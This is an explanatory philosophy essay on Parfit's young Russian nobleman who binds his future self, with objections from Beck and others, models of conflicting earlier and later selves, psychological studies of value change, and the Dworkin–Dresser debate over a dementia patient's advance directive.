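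Parfit considers the worry that people could abuse this way of thinking. A man who robbed a bank this morning might say that only his past self did it, but nobody would have to believe him. The wife differs because she is sincere and did not choose to see her husband's life as divided in two. This answers the charge of bad faith, but she could still be mistaken about how much of the young man is left.

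### Beck's objections

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's rules about promises for the sake of argument and tries to show that they do not lead to Parfit's conclusion. Under these rules, only the self who received a promise can waive it, and a promise binds only the self who made it. Parfit leans towards the second rule because it resembles the plausible claim that people can bind only themselves.

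Beck thinks the young man breaks the second rule as soon as he signs the document. The estates will come to the middle-aged man, and if that man is another self, the young man is giving away someone else's inheritance. He is entitled to sign away only what he would inherit while he is still his present self, and if he inherited then, nobody would ever ask to revoke the document.

One answer is that the document is not a promise. A father who leaves his house to a museum does not bind his children to anything, even though they will not get the house. But the father owns his house, and the young Russian does not yet own the estates. A better answer is that the middle-aged man has a claim to the estates only because he is the same person as the young man who was in line for them. Nobody named him as a separate heir, so he has to take the land with whatever the young man attached to it, just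 as someone who inherits a mortgaged house also inherits the mortgage.

This answer leaves room for the husband to object that if he is connected enough to the young man for the signature to count against him, he is also connected enough to release his wife from her promise. Parfit could reply that title to land goes with the person, who has not been replaced, while loyalty depends on connectedness, which has weakened. His view allows this reply because it leaves open how both title and loyalty work. But he would need a reason for treating the two differently, and he does not offer one.

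Beck next points out that the wife has changed too. He assumes that about twenty years have passed, and he cites Parfit's remark that he has few memories of what he experienced twenty years ago. If that much time can produce a new self in the husband, it can presumably produce one in the wife. She would then no longer have to keep a promise that an earlier self made.

Parfit partly guards against this by restricting his claim to cases where the recipient of the promise changes much more than the maker. The wife also seems to have kept the connection that matters most here, since she still has the intention to refuse that she formed earlier, and Parfit lists carrying out an old intention as an example of a direct connection. But Beck is right that if commitments weaken with connectedness, twenty years must have weakened hers somewhat. This is a problem for anyone who wants a promise to guard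 against slow changes of heart, because the promise will be weakest when it is needed.

Beck then extends the point to the marriage. If the wife is a new self, her wedding vows no longer bind her, so she is not the Russian's wife and her consent cannot revoke anything. Even if she has not changed, the vows end with the death of the spouse, and Parfit compares the loss of the young man's ideals to a death, so she would be a widow. This would give the young man what he wanted, since nobody could then revoke the document. But it takes the comparison further than Parfit does. He says that such events are like death only in certain ways, and a couple remain legally married whatever happens to their ideals. Beck's more serious point is about the moral force of the vows. If nobody can bind a later self, it is hard to see how anyone can sincerely make a promise for life.

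Beck's remaining objection is the hardest to answer. The husband has lost his socialism, but he still has many of his memories, projects and traits of character. The wife made her promise to the whole young man, not only to the socialist in him. So if she still has some duty to keep the promise, he still has some right to release her from it. Beck says it is anybody's guess whether the duty and the right cancel out.

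The number of connections between the Russian and his younger self does not explain why he cannot release his wife from her promise once he has lost his ideals. By Parfit's measure, two days in a life are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Parfit says that he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier, and the same must be true of most people. Suppose the Russian has kept his ideals, but has forgotten most of what happened to him at twenty-five. He discovers that a corrupt official will seize the land as soon as the document takes effect, and he asks his wife to revoke it so that he can get the land to the peasants by another route. Surely he can release her. Since he is also only weakly connected to his younger self, the other husband must lack this power because he has lost his ideals.

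Parfit can reply that the young man told her this when he said which part of himself was essential, and that she promised on that understanding. Psychologists have studied whether people in general see moral change as a change in who someone is, but the wife does not need a general theory if her husband has told her what to look for. This is the best reply available, and it makes her refusal reasonable. However, it means the terms of the promise settle who can waive it, which the example of the general was meant to rule out. If the terms can do that, she does not need the idea that her husband has been replaced.

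Parfit admits that talk of successive selves suits only lives with a sharp break, and that where change is smooth we should speak directly of degrees of connectedness. The Russian's ideals fade gradually, so if he asked his wife every year from the age of thirty to fifty to let him revoke the document, it would be hard to pick the first year in which he could no longer release her from her promise. She might let him keep a little more of the land each year, but the document as Parfit describes it has to be either revoked or left alone.

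The young man could have avoided most of these difficulties by having his wife make her promise to the peasants instead of to him. Then only they could have released her from it, however much her husband had changed. This would not settle whether he should have tied up the land at all.

### Ideals and mere desires

The young man puts his present values above the ones he expects to have later, and it is fair to ask why. Thomas Nagel discussed a similar case in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which Parfit quotes. Someone values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel thinks he could respond in two ways. He might be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he ignores them when deciding what to do now. Or he might treat both sets of values as preferences, and accept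 the principle that people should live in whatever style they choose. He would then have to be prudent and keep the paths to respectability open.

Parfit uses the case to argue against the theory that it is rational to do whatever best serves one's own interests over a whole life. If a person's interests consist in getting what he wants, then under this theory he should give equal weight to all his present and future desires. Nagel's young man must then avoid joining political movements or signing petitions that might seriously embarrass him in middle age, unless the benefits are large enough. He may give his later values less weight because he might never hold them, but not because he finds them contemptible. Parfit thinks it is clearly irrational for the young man to give what he believes to be worthless the same weight as what he believes to be justified.

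Some desires are not like this. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later came to want something else. He then lost the desire without thinking any less of poetry. If he had foreseen this at twenty, he could have regretted it, but he could not have said that his older self would be making a mistake. Other desires are for things we want only if we still want them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then, so she has no reason to bind herself to swim.

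The Russian's socialism is an ideal in Parfit's sense. He thinks the peasants ought to have the land, and that this will still be true after he stops believing it. That gives him a reason to bind himself that the young poet lacked. It also explains why he does not treat his later opinion as evidence. If he did, as Parfit points out, he would in effect have changed his mind already. So a man who foresees a change in his ideals and still keeps them must think the change will be for the worse, or at least no improvement.

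This may look arrogant. People of fifty have usually heard more arguments than people of twenty-five, and Parfit takes seriously the question of why anyone should assume that he is more likely to be right now. But he thinks that if this doubt succeeds, it also applies to other people's ideals. The young man would have to give equal weight to the ideals of everyone who is as likely to be right as he is, including some peasants, and his older self would be only one of these many people.

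Parfit's argument also applies to the older man. He now believes the land should stay in the family, and he has no more reason than the young man to act on ideals he rejects. Each is right by his own values, as are the woman who pledged her house and the woman who wants it back.

### When both selves pay

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2017) accepts this kind of conflict as a normal part of rational life. He argues that, when we judge whether someone is rational, we should treat the person's earlier and later selves as we would two different people. What someone wants at other times has no special role in what rationality requires of him now. On this view, neither the young man who binds himself nor the older man who tries to get out of it makes a mistake, although their choices together can lead to a bad result.

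Suppose it costs the young man 10 to bind himself and the older man 10 to undo it. The older man keeps the land, and 20 has gone to lawyers. Both would have preferred that he keep the land without either of them spending anything. If the young man foresaw this, he would save his money. The waste is harder to avoid when each payment makes a difference whatever the other self does.

Suppose, for example, that giving the land to the peasants is worth 100 to the young man and that keeping it is worth 60 to his older self. Each values the opposite result at 0. If neither hires a lawyer, there is a 50% chance that the courts will uphold the gift. The chance rises to 80% if only the young man hires one, falls to 20% if only the older man does, and stays at 50% if both do. Each lawyer costs 10, and both selves count every fee as a loss because the fees come out of the same fortune.

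| Who pays | Peasants' chance of the land | Value to the young man | Value to the older man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50 | 30 |
| Young man only | 80% | 80 − 10 = 70 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Older man only | 20% | 20 − 10 = 10 | 48 − 10 = 38 |
| Both | 50% | 50 − 20 = 30 | 30 − 20 = 10 |

Whatever the other does, paying leaves the young man better off by 20 and the older man better off by 8. So both pay, and they end up with 30 and 10 when they could have had 50 and 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other, although both would be better off if neither informed. Two people in this position might be able to sign an agreement. But the young man cannot negotiate with someone who does not exist yet, and by the time the older man could agree to anything, the young man has already paid the first fee.

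The waste does not show that binding oneself is irrational. If the young man finds a bond that the older man cannot contest, he pays his 10 once, the peasants get the land without a fight, and he values the result at 90. So the risk of waste counts mainly against bonds that a later self can pay to contest. A wife who will not sign is useful because no lawyer can sign for her. But the older man then gets nothing and has also lost 10, which makes it more pressing whether the young man should have taken him into account.

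### Giving each self a weight

One simple answer is that he need not. He should do what best serves his present values, and the older man can do the same when his turn comes. Richard Pettigrew disagrees. He spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he cared about. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he says that in such situations he should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, rather than as a single unified person.

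In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) develops this into a theory in which a person averages the values of these selves, giving some more weight than others. One of his examples resembles the Russian's case. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires, and he could not reverse the decision if he accepted. He would like to accept now, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

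The Russian's choice can be worked out in the same manner. Let w be the weight of his present self, and let his older self have the rest, 1 − w. The values are those in the table, without the lawyers. Giving the land away scores 100 × w, and keeping it scores 60 × (1 − w). Giving wins if

100w > 60(1 − w), which means w > 60/160 = 0.375.

With equal weights, giving wins 50 to 30. If the present self's weight is only 0.3, keeping wins 42 to 30. If both selves count the act of binding as a loss of 10, binding is better only when the present self's weight is above 0.4375.

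These results assume that the young man's 100 and the older man's 60 are on the same scale, and it is not obvious how to check this across twenty years. Another rule gives each self's favourite outcome a value of 1 and its least favourite a value of 0, however strongly that self feels. Giving would then score higher only if the present self had a weight above 0.5, so at a weight of 0.45 giving scores higher on the first scale and keeping on the second.

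The weights also need a justification. One possibility is to weight each set of values by how long he holds it. If the young man is twenty-five, keeps his ideals until he is forty and dies at seventy, he will spend fifteen years as a socialist and thirty as a contented landowner. His present self then has a weight of one third, and keeping the land wins by 40 to about 33. Counting years makes some sense for a choice about where to live, but little sense here, because holding a view about who should own the land for longer does not make it more likely to be true.

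Another possibility is to weight the two selves by connectedness, on the idea that people may reasonably care less about later selves who will have less in common with them. If the older man counts half as much as the young man, the present self's weight is two thirds, and giving comes out well ahead. Any discount of this kind favours giving, since the older man would need more than one and two-thirds times the young man's weight for keeping to come out ahead. But while weak connections may give the young man less reason to care how the older man fares, they also make the older man more like somebody else, whose inheritance the young man has less right to give away. This is Beck's complaint about the land. A similar problem comes up with dementia, where it is unclear how much say a person should have over the later patient who shares few of her memories or concerns.

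The young man could also say that his present self deserves more weight because his present ideals are the right ones. If he is entitled to say this, he does not need the weights to justify giving the land away. He should give it away because the peasants ought to have it, and he would have the same reason if he expected to stay a socialist all his life.

It may help to look at who will live with the result. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay an extra £50 into his pension scheme now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't enjoy it then. Only the ninety-year-old Erik will go on the rides, so it seems right to give his tastes at that age nearly all the weight. The Russian's estates are more like the house pledged to charity. The peasants have the most at stake, and averaging the opinions of the younger and older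 Russian leaves them out.

If the peasants have a strong enough claim to the land, the older man ought to hand it over even if he never signed anything, and the bond only makes him do what he should. If they have no such claim, the young man has forced a competent adult to give up land because of a mistaken belief he no longer holds. So the case for binding depends largely on whether the young man is right about the land, which he cannot find out by weighing his younger self against his older one.

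## Whether people can foresee how their values will change

The young Russian thought his ideals might fade and that losing them would corrupt him. Psychologists have studied how well people predict such changes and which changes make someone seem like a different person.

### Expecting too little change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, report that people of all ages think they have changed a lot in the past decade but will change much less in the next. For their study of values, they recruited 2,717 adults through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Participants rated the personal importance of ten values, such as security, success and hedonism. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others gave the ratings they expected to give in ten years.

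The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, 30-year-olds' predictions and 40-year-olds' memories cover the same decade of life. The younger group predicted less change than the older group remembered. The standardized regression coefficient for predicting rather than remembering was −0.46, compared with −0.14 in a similar study of personality and −0.19 in one of preferences, such as people's favourite music. The gap for values was smaller among older participants, but the coefficient was still −0.34 among those over fifty.

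The gap could arise because people remember too much change, rather than because they predict too little. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complains that the researchers relied on memory when they needed data on actual change. They did check their personality results against a survey of 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The Americans' two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, current personality had a correlation of 0.51 with remembered personality and 0.65 with predicted personality. A higher correlation means less change, so the memories looked about right and the predictions looked too stable. But people rarely answer a test exactly the same way twice, even if they have not changed, so the Americans probably changed less than 0.52 suggests. The researchers made no such check for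 values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg has a different objection, which the science writer David Berreby explains. Suppose a woman thinks that each of her five favourite things has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. If someone asks her about them one at a time, her best answer is "the same" every time. She therefore predicts no changes, but she isn't under any illusion, because she expects two on average and is 92% sure that there will be at least one.

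Quoidbach and colleagues partly avoid this problem in another study by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person and how much they would change. People again predicted less change than those ten years older reported. But the objection probably explains some of the result for preferences. Participants in that study answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt. The coefficient was −0.06 on that scale, but −0.19 when the researchers reduced the answers to "same" or "different".

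A better test is to follow the same people over time. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American college students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. Across measures of personality, values and knowledge, participants predicted less change than their later answers showed, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. They also remembered too little change, by 0.51 standard deviations.

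Inconsistent answers may also have inflated these figures. The pattern appeared on every measure except a ten-item personality test, which was more reliable than the shorter personality test that did show it. When a separate group took the ten-item test twice in two weeks, their two scores correlated at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the shorter test. The researchers give no comparable figure for values.

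They also found that people tend to expect improvement. In the year-long study, students whose personality scores fell had predicted an average rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores dropped by 12.3. Those whose scores rose had predicted a rise of 7.7 and gained 13.1. Errors in predicting values were also larger among people whose ratings fell. But the researchers counted caring more about almost any value as an improvement, because most people in a preliminary survey said they would welcome it. A student who came to care more about power therefore counted as improving, though the young Russian would almost certainly have disagreed.

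Whether people seem to expect too little change can also depend on whether the direction of change is counted. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 Americans and concluded that most predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, replied with figures that explain the disagreement. Regardless of direction, people's satisfaction changed by an average of 0.97 points on an 11-point scale, and they had predicted 0.82. But only 36% predicted too little change, and those in their thirties, forties and fifties expected more improvement than they got. Satisfaction is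 not a value, but people can also expect roughly the right amount of change in their values and be wrong about the direction.

The newest and largest study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about personality. The researchers asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, then compared the answers with surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans thought personality changed less than nearly everything else, but in the surveys it changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and sometimes more. The measure most like a value was the importance of religion, and its average changed the least of the 32 measures over the lifespan. Individuals may still have changed their convictions, since some could have become more religious while others became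 less so.

### Do young idealists become conservative?

The political scientists Johnathan Peterson, Kevin Smith and John Hibbing found that people mostly keep their political beliefs as they age (Gayman 2019, *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time*). They used the Michigan Youth-Parent Socialization Panel Study, which followed the same people over much of their adult lives. Their results partly support the old saying that anyone who is not a liberal at twenty has no heart, and anyone who is not a conservative by thirty has no brain, because a larger share of liberals than of conservatives changed their beliefs.

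The economist Sam Peltzman finds a much larger shift in General Social Surveys of Americans from 1974 to 2018. He scores liberals as −1, moderates as 0 and conservatives as 1, and compares people born around the same time at different ages. The average score generally becomes more conservative with age, and the change is visible by the mid-forties, according to Chicago Booth's *There Are Two Americas, and Age Is the Divider*. Chicago Booth describes the young as disproportionately liberal and people near retirement as disproportionately conservative to the same degree.

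These findings can be reconciled because Peltzman follows birth groups, not individuals, and a group's average can shift a good deal while most of its members keep their views. Suppose that 100 liberals and 100 conservatives are 25 years old. Over the next twenty years, 20 of the liberals become conservative and 5 of the conservatives become liberal. The group now has 85 liberals and 115 conservatives, and its average has risen from 0 to 0.15, but 80% of the original liberals are still liberal.

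Peltzman also relies on what people call themselves, and someone can start calling herself conservative without changing her mind about any policy. Similarly, the magazine Generations describes recent studies that followed individuals and found that Americans quite often switch parties as they age, particularly from Democratic to Republican, but rarely change their political opinions, especially late in life. Past generations may also be a poor guide to the next one. Northeastern University's *Are millennials getting more conservative as they age?* notes that some research suggests younger generations are becoming more liberal.

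A young idealist who is sure that she will become conservative is therefore probably wrong, but she can reasonably think that she might. The Russian claimed only that he might lose his ideals. A bond can be worthwhile even if the change is unlikely, just as fire insurance is worthwhile even if the house will probably never burn down. If his ideals last, he will give the land away anyway, so he will lose little by having bound himself.

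The bond could harm him more if his values change in a direction he did not foresee. By forty-four, the woman who pledged her house to a charity for homeless families might have become more radical and want to give it to a tenants' cooperative. Her friend would then have to refuse a request that she might have liked at thirty-five. She has to choose now which later requests the friend should refuse, so it is not enough for her to know that her values may change.

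If people do underestimate how much they will change, they probably bind themselves too rarely against changes they would regret. But they may also commit too much to what they value now. In another study by Quoidbach and colleagues, people said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band perform in ten years. People asked to name their favourite band from ten years ago would pay only $80 to see it the following week. Some of those older bands may have been past their best. Still, someone who ties up a fortune for an ideal could likewise overestimate how much they will care about it later.

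### When a change looks like corruption

In 1848, an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of the railway worker Phineas Gage's brain. He survived, but he became crueller, and some friends and relatives said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often cite him as evidence that a big enough change can make someone seem like a different person. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) suspected that the direction of the change matters too.

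Tobia gave 140 people one of two stories about an injured worker called Phineas, who changes either from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. They then rated their agreement with two characters, Art, who thinks that Phineas has changed but is still the same person, and Bart, who thinks that the original Phineas no longer exists. Tobia then gave another 140 people either Parfit's story of the Russian or a reversed version, in which the young man opposes socialism and makes his wife promise not to let him give the land away later.

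| Change | Average rating (1 = same person, 7 = different person) |
|---|---|
| Phineas becomes cruel | 3.26 |
| Phineas becomes kind | 2.61 |
| The Russian stops wanting to give the land away | 3.63 |
| The Russian starts wanting to give the land away | 2.85 |

The differences are modest, at 0.36 standard deviations for Phineas and 0.40 for the Russian. If we picked one reader of each Phineas story at random, the one who read about him becoming cruel would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. All four averages are below the midpoint of 4, so readers leaned towards seeing even the "corrupted" Russian as the same person.

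The experiment on the Russian is weaker evidence than the one on Phineas. Tobia describes Art as believing that the wife is free to break her promise, and Bart as believing that she is not. The peasants get the land if Bart is right in the original story and if Art is right in the reversed one. Readers who simply wanted the peasants to have the land would therefore produce the same pattern without thinking about identity. The results may also contain a misprint, since the standard deviation Tobia gives for the original story, 2.85, is also the average for the reversed one. If that figure is correct, the difference between the two stories falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

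Relatives of people with brain diseases seem to judge in a similar way. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) examined families affected by Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The study included 248 relatives, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*. In its statistical models, the sense that a patient was no longer the same person came mainly from damage to the patient's moral traits. Memory loss had no measurable effect, and frontotemporal dementia had the greatest effect of the three diseases.

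This supports the young Russian's claim that his ideals matter more to who he is than his memories do. It is weaker evidence about whether his later self will have lost his reason, because brain damage caused these patients' moral changes and need not cause his. Everett, Skorburg and Livingston, in *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, call the general finding the "moral self effect" and question how researchers measure identity. For example, a daughter who says her father is a different person may mean only that he has changed enormously.

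People also seem to treat changes they approve of as revealing who someone really is. Molouki and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, who found that people associate improvements in others, but not declines, with a "true self". A socialist and a landowner could therefore disagree about whether the Russian's change reveals his true self or departs from it.

### What the word "corrupted" can prove

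Tobia thinks his results leave philosophers with a choice. If the direction of a change, for better or worse, doesn't affect whether someone is the same person, then people's reactions to these stories are poor evidence about identity. If it does, philosophers have to decide whether a change is for the worse before they can decide whether the person has survived it.

Neither view gives the Russian's wife an independent reason to refuse him. On the first, she should put little trust in her feeling that the young man is gone. On the second, her feeling may be right, but only if the young man was right about the land, which is what he and his older self disagree about. Tobia suggests that the same effect may influence whether people think an old directive applies to a patient with Alzheimer's. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, he also reports an experiment suggesting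 that the direction of a change affects people's neuroethical judgments.

The young man's prediction that his later self will be corrupt is also weak evidence that this later self will have lost his reason. Suppose his wife thinks there is a 20% chance that her husband's judgment will be impaired if he ever asks for the land back. Suppose also that the young man would call his later self corrupt 95% of the time if that self were impaired, and 90% of the time if he were thinking clearly but his values had changed. The young man's prediction should then raise her estimate only from 20% to about 21%.

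This doesn't show that the young man is wrong. A kind man who becomes cruel has become worse, and people who say so have to rely on their own values. Experiments on how people judge cannot show whose values are right. In most of these experiments, people judge changes in someone else, and Tobia notes that they may judge changes in themselves differently. The young man can still argue that his later self will reason well but be wrong about the land. To do that, he has to defend his views on land, not just say that his later self will be corrupt.

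The older man's opinion of himself is not much better evidence. Molouki and colleagues cite earlier research in which people credited themselves with more desirable traits now than in the past, so he will probably think he has grown up. His wife could learn more by asking him whether a neighbour should give his land to the peasants. If he says yes, he has kept his ideals and is making an exception for himself. If he says no, his values have probably changed, and she will have to decide what she thinks about the land.

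## Margo: the dispute between then-self and now-self

The Russian's wife can ask her husband what he believes and argue with him about it, but a doctor cannot do this with a patient who has severe dementia. The doctor may have only the patient's advance directive, a document in which a competent person says how others should treat her once she is no longer competent. Competence here means the ability to understand and make a particular decision. Writers on dementia call the person who wrote the directive the then-self, and the patient doctors would apply it to the now-self.

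Much of the debate concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student and described in a medical journal in 1991. Carter (2022) reports in *Advance Directives* that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order, and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik still thought her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known.

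In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, describes the directive as allowing only palliative care, which eases symptoms without trying to cure. Margo and her happiness are real, but the directive and the illness that would bring it into force are imaginary. Suppose she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

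### Dworkin's case for the directive

Dworkin had worked out his view of autonomy before Firlik wrote about Margo. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asks why anyone should respect a choice that seems bad for the person making it. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. He rejects this view because people also have a right to do what they themselves think is bad for them. For example, many smokers would prefer not to smoke, and a patient may turn down treatment she needs so that someone else can have it.

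Dworkin prefers what he calls the integrity view, which holds that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own character and convictions. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life, because he has a right to live by his own values even if nobody else shares them.

On this view, the right to autonomy depends on the ability to see particular decisions as part of a whole life. Dworkin distinguishes this ability from competence to make a single decision, which a patient may keep for some matters and lose for others. Someone who can no longer manage her investments may still know whether she wants to stay at home. But he thinks people with serious dementia have lost the broader ability, so their present choices no longer have the authority of a competent adult's, though they still have a right to good care. Margo's then-self did have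 the broader ability, and she used it to decide how her life should end. Dworkin calls the right to have such a decision respected precedent autonomy.

The obvious objection is that a later wish normally cancels an earlier one. Dworkin replies by returning to the Jehovah's Witness, who has now signed a document telling doctors to refuse him blood even if he begs for it. Dworkin thinks they should give him the blood if he begs while he is in his right mind, even if he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident has deranged him, and he would be just as appalled on recovering to find that he had been given a transfusion, Dworkin thinks they should refuse. The deranged man's plea therefore lacks authority because he is deranged, whatever he will think later.

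By the same reasoning, Margo can no longer cancel her directive. Dworkin admits that many people would be outraged if doctors let a patient die while she pleaded to live. He accepts that doctors might find it impossible to refuse her, or have good reasons to treat her, but he insists that treating her would violate her autonomy. He also limits the argument to people who actually decided what should happen in the situation they are now in. If a family guesses that an active, lively woman would not have wanted to go on like this, they are not exercising her autonomy for her.

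A doctor might reply that antibiotics would be better for Margo, even if they violate her autonomy. Dworkin tries to rule this out in *Life's Dominion* by distinguishing two kinds of interests. People have experiential interests in things they do because they enjoy the experience, such as eating a good meal. They have critical interests in what makes their lives go well by their own convictions, such as raising their children well. Dworkin believes Margo still has critical interests, even though she has no present opinion about them because she can no longer think about her life as a whole. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, quotes Dworkin's comparison between the last stage of a life and the last scene of a play, which can affect the whole work.

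Dworkin thinks critical interests matter more than experiential ones. So if the then-self was convinced that having dementia at the end of her life would make that life worse, dying of pneumonia is better for Margo overall. Respect for her autonomy and concern for her good would both lead the doctors to withhold the antibiotics.

### What she could not know when she signed

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. She also doubts that critical interests should have such priority. According to Carter, she points out that many people take life one day at a time and do not sharply separate their projects from their pleasures.

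Dresser's best-known objection is that people cannot foresee what dementia will be like for them. Byers (2020) explains in *Eudaimonia and well-being* that a person writing a directive cannot know how her values and enjoyment of life will change or what treatments and therapies will be available, so the directive is not a well-informed expression of what she wants after dementia begins.

This matters most if Margo signed the refusal of treatment because she predicted that she would be frightened and miserable. In that case she was mistaken about a fact, and letting her die would not achieve what she wanted. She is then like the woman who discovers that her charity is a fraud, except that Margo cannot explain the mistake.

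But not everyone who signs such a directive is making a prediction. Hawkins imagines a woman called Rupina who knows that some people with dementia are happy and that refusing treatment could shorten her life considerably. She signs anyway because she dislikes the thought of her life ending with a demented phase. When she develops dementia, she is happy, and she tells her carers that she is afraid of dying. If someone had told her when she signed that she would enjoy herself, she would have said that this was irrelevant to her decision.

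Dworkin anticipated part of Dresser's objection. In 1986, he wrote that the evidentiary view gives little reason to follow a directive, since people are poor judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered. He can accept this because he rejects the evidentiary view. So poor foresight casts doubt on whether dying is good for Margo, but it is a weaker objection to her right to decide.

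Dresser had raised a more radical doubt in a 1986 article. If dementia destroys enough of someone's memory and character, the patient may not be the person who signed the directive, and nobody has a right to refuse antibiotics for a stranger. Dworkin thinks identity survives even the most serious dementia, but says he would have to abandon many of his arguments if he were wrong.

Margo's psychological connectedness to her then-self is weak, but that alone does not make her a different person. If she were, the woman who signed the directive would be dead, and her heirs could claim her house. Hawkins agrees with Dworkin that the patient is the same woman.

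Some defenders of directives go further and say that dementia breaks down one self without creating another. The Russian acquired coherent new convictions that he could defend, whereas a patient like Margo, they argue, has only the remains of her old ones. They conclude that her then-self's view of her life is the only complete one she has, so doctors should follow it and let her die. This may describe many patients well, but Margo does not need a rival view of her life to have a reason to stay alive. Doctors treat a baby's pneumonia even though the baby has no view of its life.

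### Whether Margo can still value things

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska rejects Dworkin's assumptions that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. She thinks many of them can still value things, not just want them. As Carter explains, someone who values a thing believes she is right to do so, ties her self-respect to it, and thinks it matters even if she never experiences it.

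Suppose a patient keeps trying to give part of her lunch to another resident who looks thin. She thinks this is the right thing to do and is ashamed when she forgets. She would want the other woman to eat even if she never saw it happen. She may have no idea how this fits into the story of her life, and a nurse may have to make sure the food arrives. Jaworska thinks the patient can still be autonomous, because autonomy is mainly a matter of having convictions, and other people can help carry them out.

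If Margo can value things in this way, she has critical interests now, and Jaworska's argument favours giving her the antibiotics. Firlik's description leaves some doubt about whether she can. Painting the same picture every day might be important to her or only a pleasant habit, and how she reacts when a picture goes wrong could help her carers tell which. The stage of the disease matters too. Hawkins notes that Dworkin claims to discuss only the last stage of Alzheimer's, although his examples seem to describe the middle stage, when people can often do more.

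Even if Margo does value things, her present values conflict with her then-self's. Jaworska seems to think the present values should come first, but Hawkins points out that someone could accept everything Jaworska says about valuing and still side with the then-self.

Carter suggests an argument Dworkin could use. If a powerful hallucinogenic drug made a woman announce values that clashed sharply with her character, it would be strange to treat them as authentic, and she would not want to be held to them afterwards. Dementia also alters the mind, so perhaps the values it produces are not authentic either. But people can usually find out what a drugged person really values by waiting for the drug to wear off, and Margo's dementia will not wear off.

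### The good of a whole life

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan agrees with Dworkin that it would be best to let a patient like Margo die, but for different reasons. According to Hawkins, he thinks that how much someone should care about another part of her life depends on how closely her mind at that time is linked to her mind now. Being the same person justifies only minimal concern by itself. The links between Margo and her then-self are weak, so each has little reason to care about the other.

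Suppose a few more contented years are worth 30 to Margo, and avoiding a life that ends in dementia was worth 20 to her then-self. Suppose also that each counts the other's stake at a tenth of its value. The then-self weighs 20 against 3 and refuses the antibiotics. Margo weighs 30 against 2, so it is in her interest to have them.

We cannot tell from these weights which of the two should prevail, because the link is equally weak in both directions. As Hawkins points out, McMahan's theory favours treating the patient if we consider only what is good for her now. McMahan reaches the opposite conclusion by also considering the value of her life as a whole. In a passage that Byers quotes, he calls a period of life with dementia "an excrescence dangling at the end", alien to the unified life that came before. He would follow the directive out of respect for that earlier life.

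*Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* uses McMahan's own premise against him. If the patient is only weakly connected to the woman who signed the directive, the directive should have correspondingly less authority over her. Beck made much the same complaint about the young Russian, who gave away an inheritance that would come to someone only weakly connected to him.

Hawkins rejects the idea that the then-self has separate interests that compete with the patient's. She imagines someone who must spend money on one of two strangers, who would benefit equally. If one is dead and could benefit only by having old wishes fulfilled, the living one surely has a much stronger claim. The then-self no longer exists either, so if doctors think of her as a separate party, they should give her wishes less weight than the living patient's.

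Hawkins also denies that dying could be good for Margo because of what it does for her life as a whole. She argues from what she calls the non-alienness principle:

X is good in itself for a person at time t only if she responds positively to X at t, or would if she were aware of X.

The response can be a pleasant feeling or a favourable judgment. The principle allows for goods that a person does not know about, as long as she would welcome them if she knew. It also allows that unpleasant things can be useful. A child who hates broccoli may be better off eating it, but only because it keeps her healthy enough to do things she enjoys.

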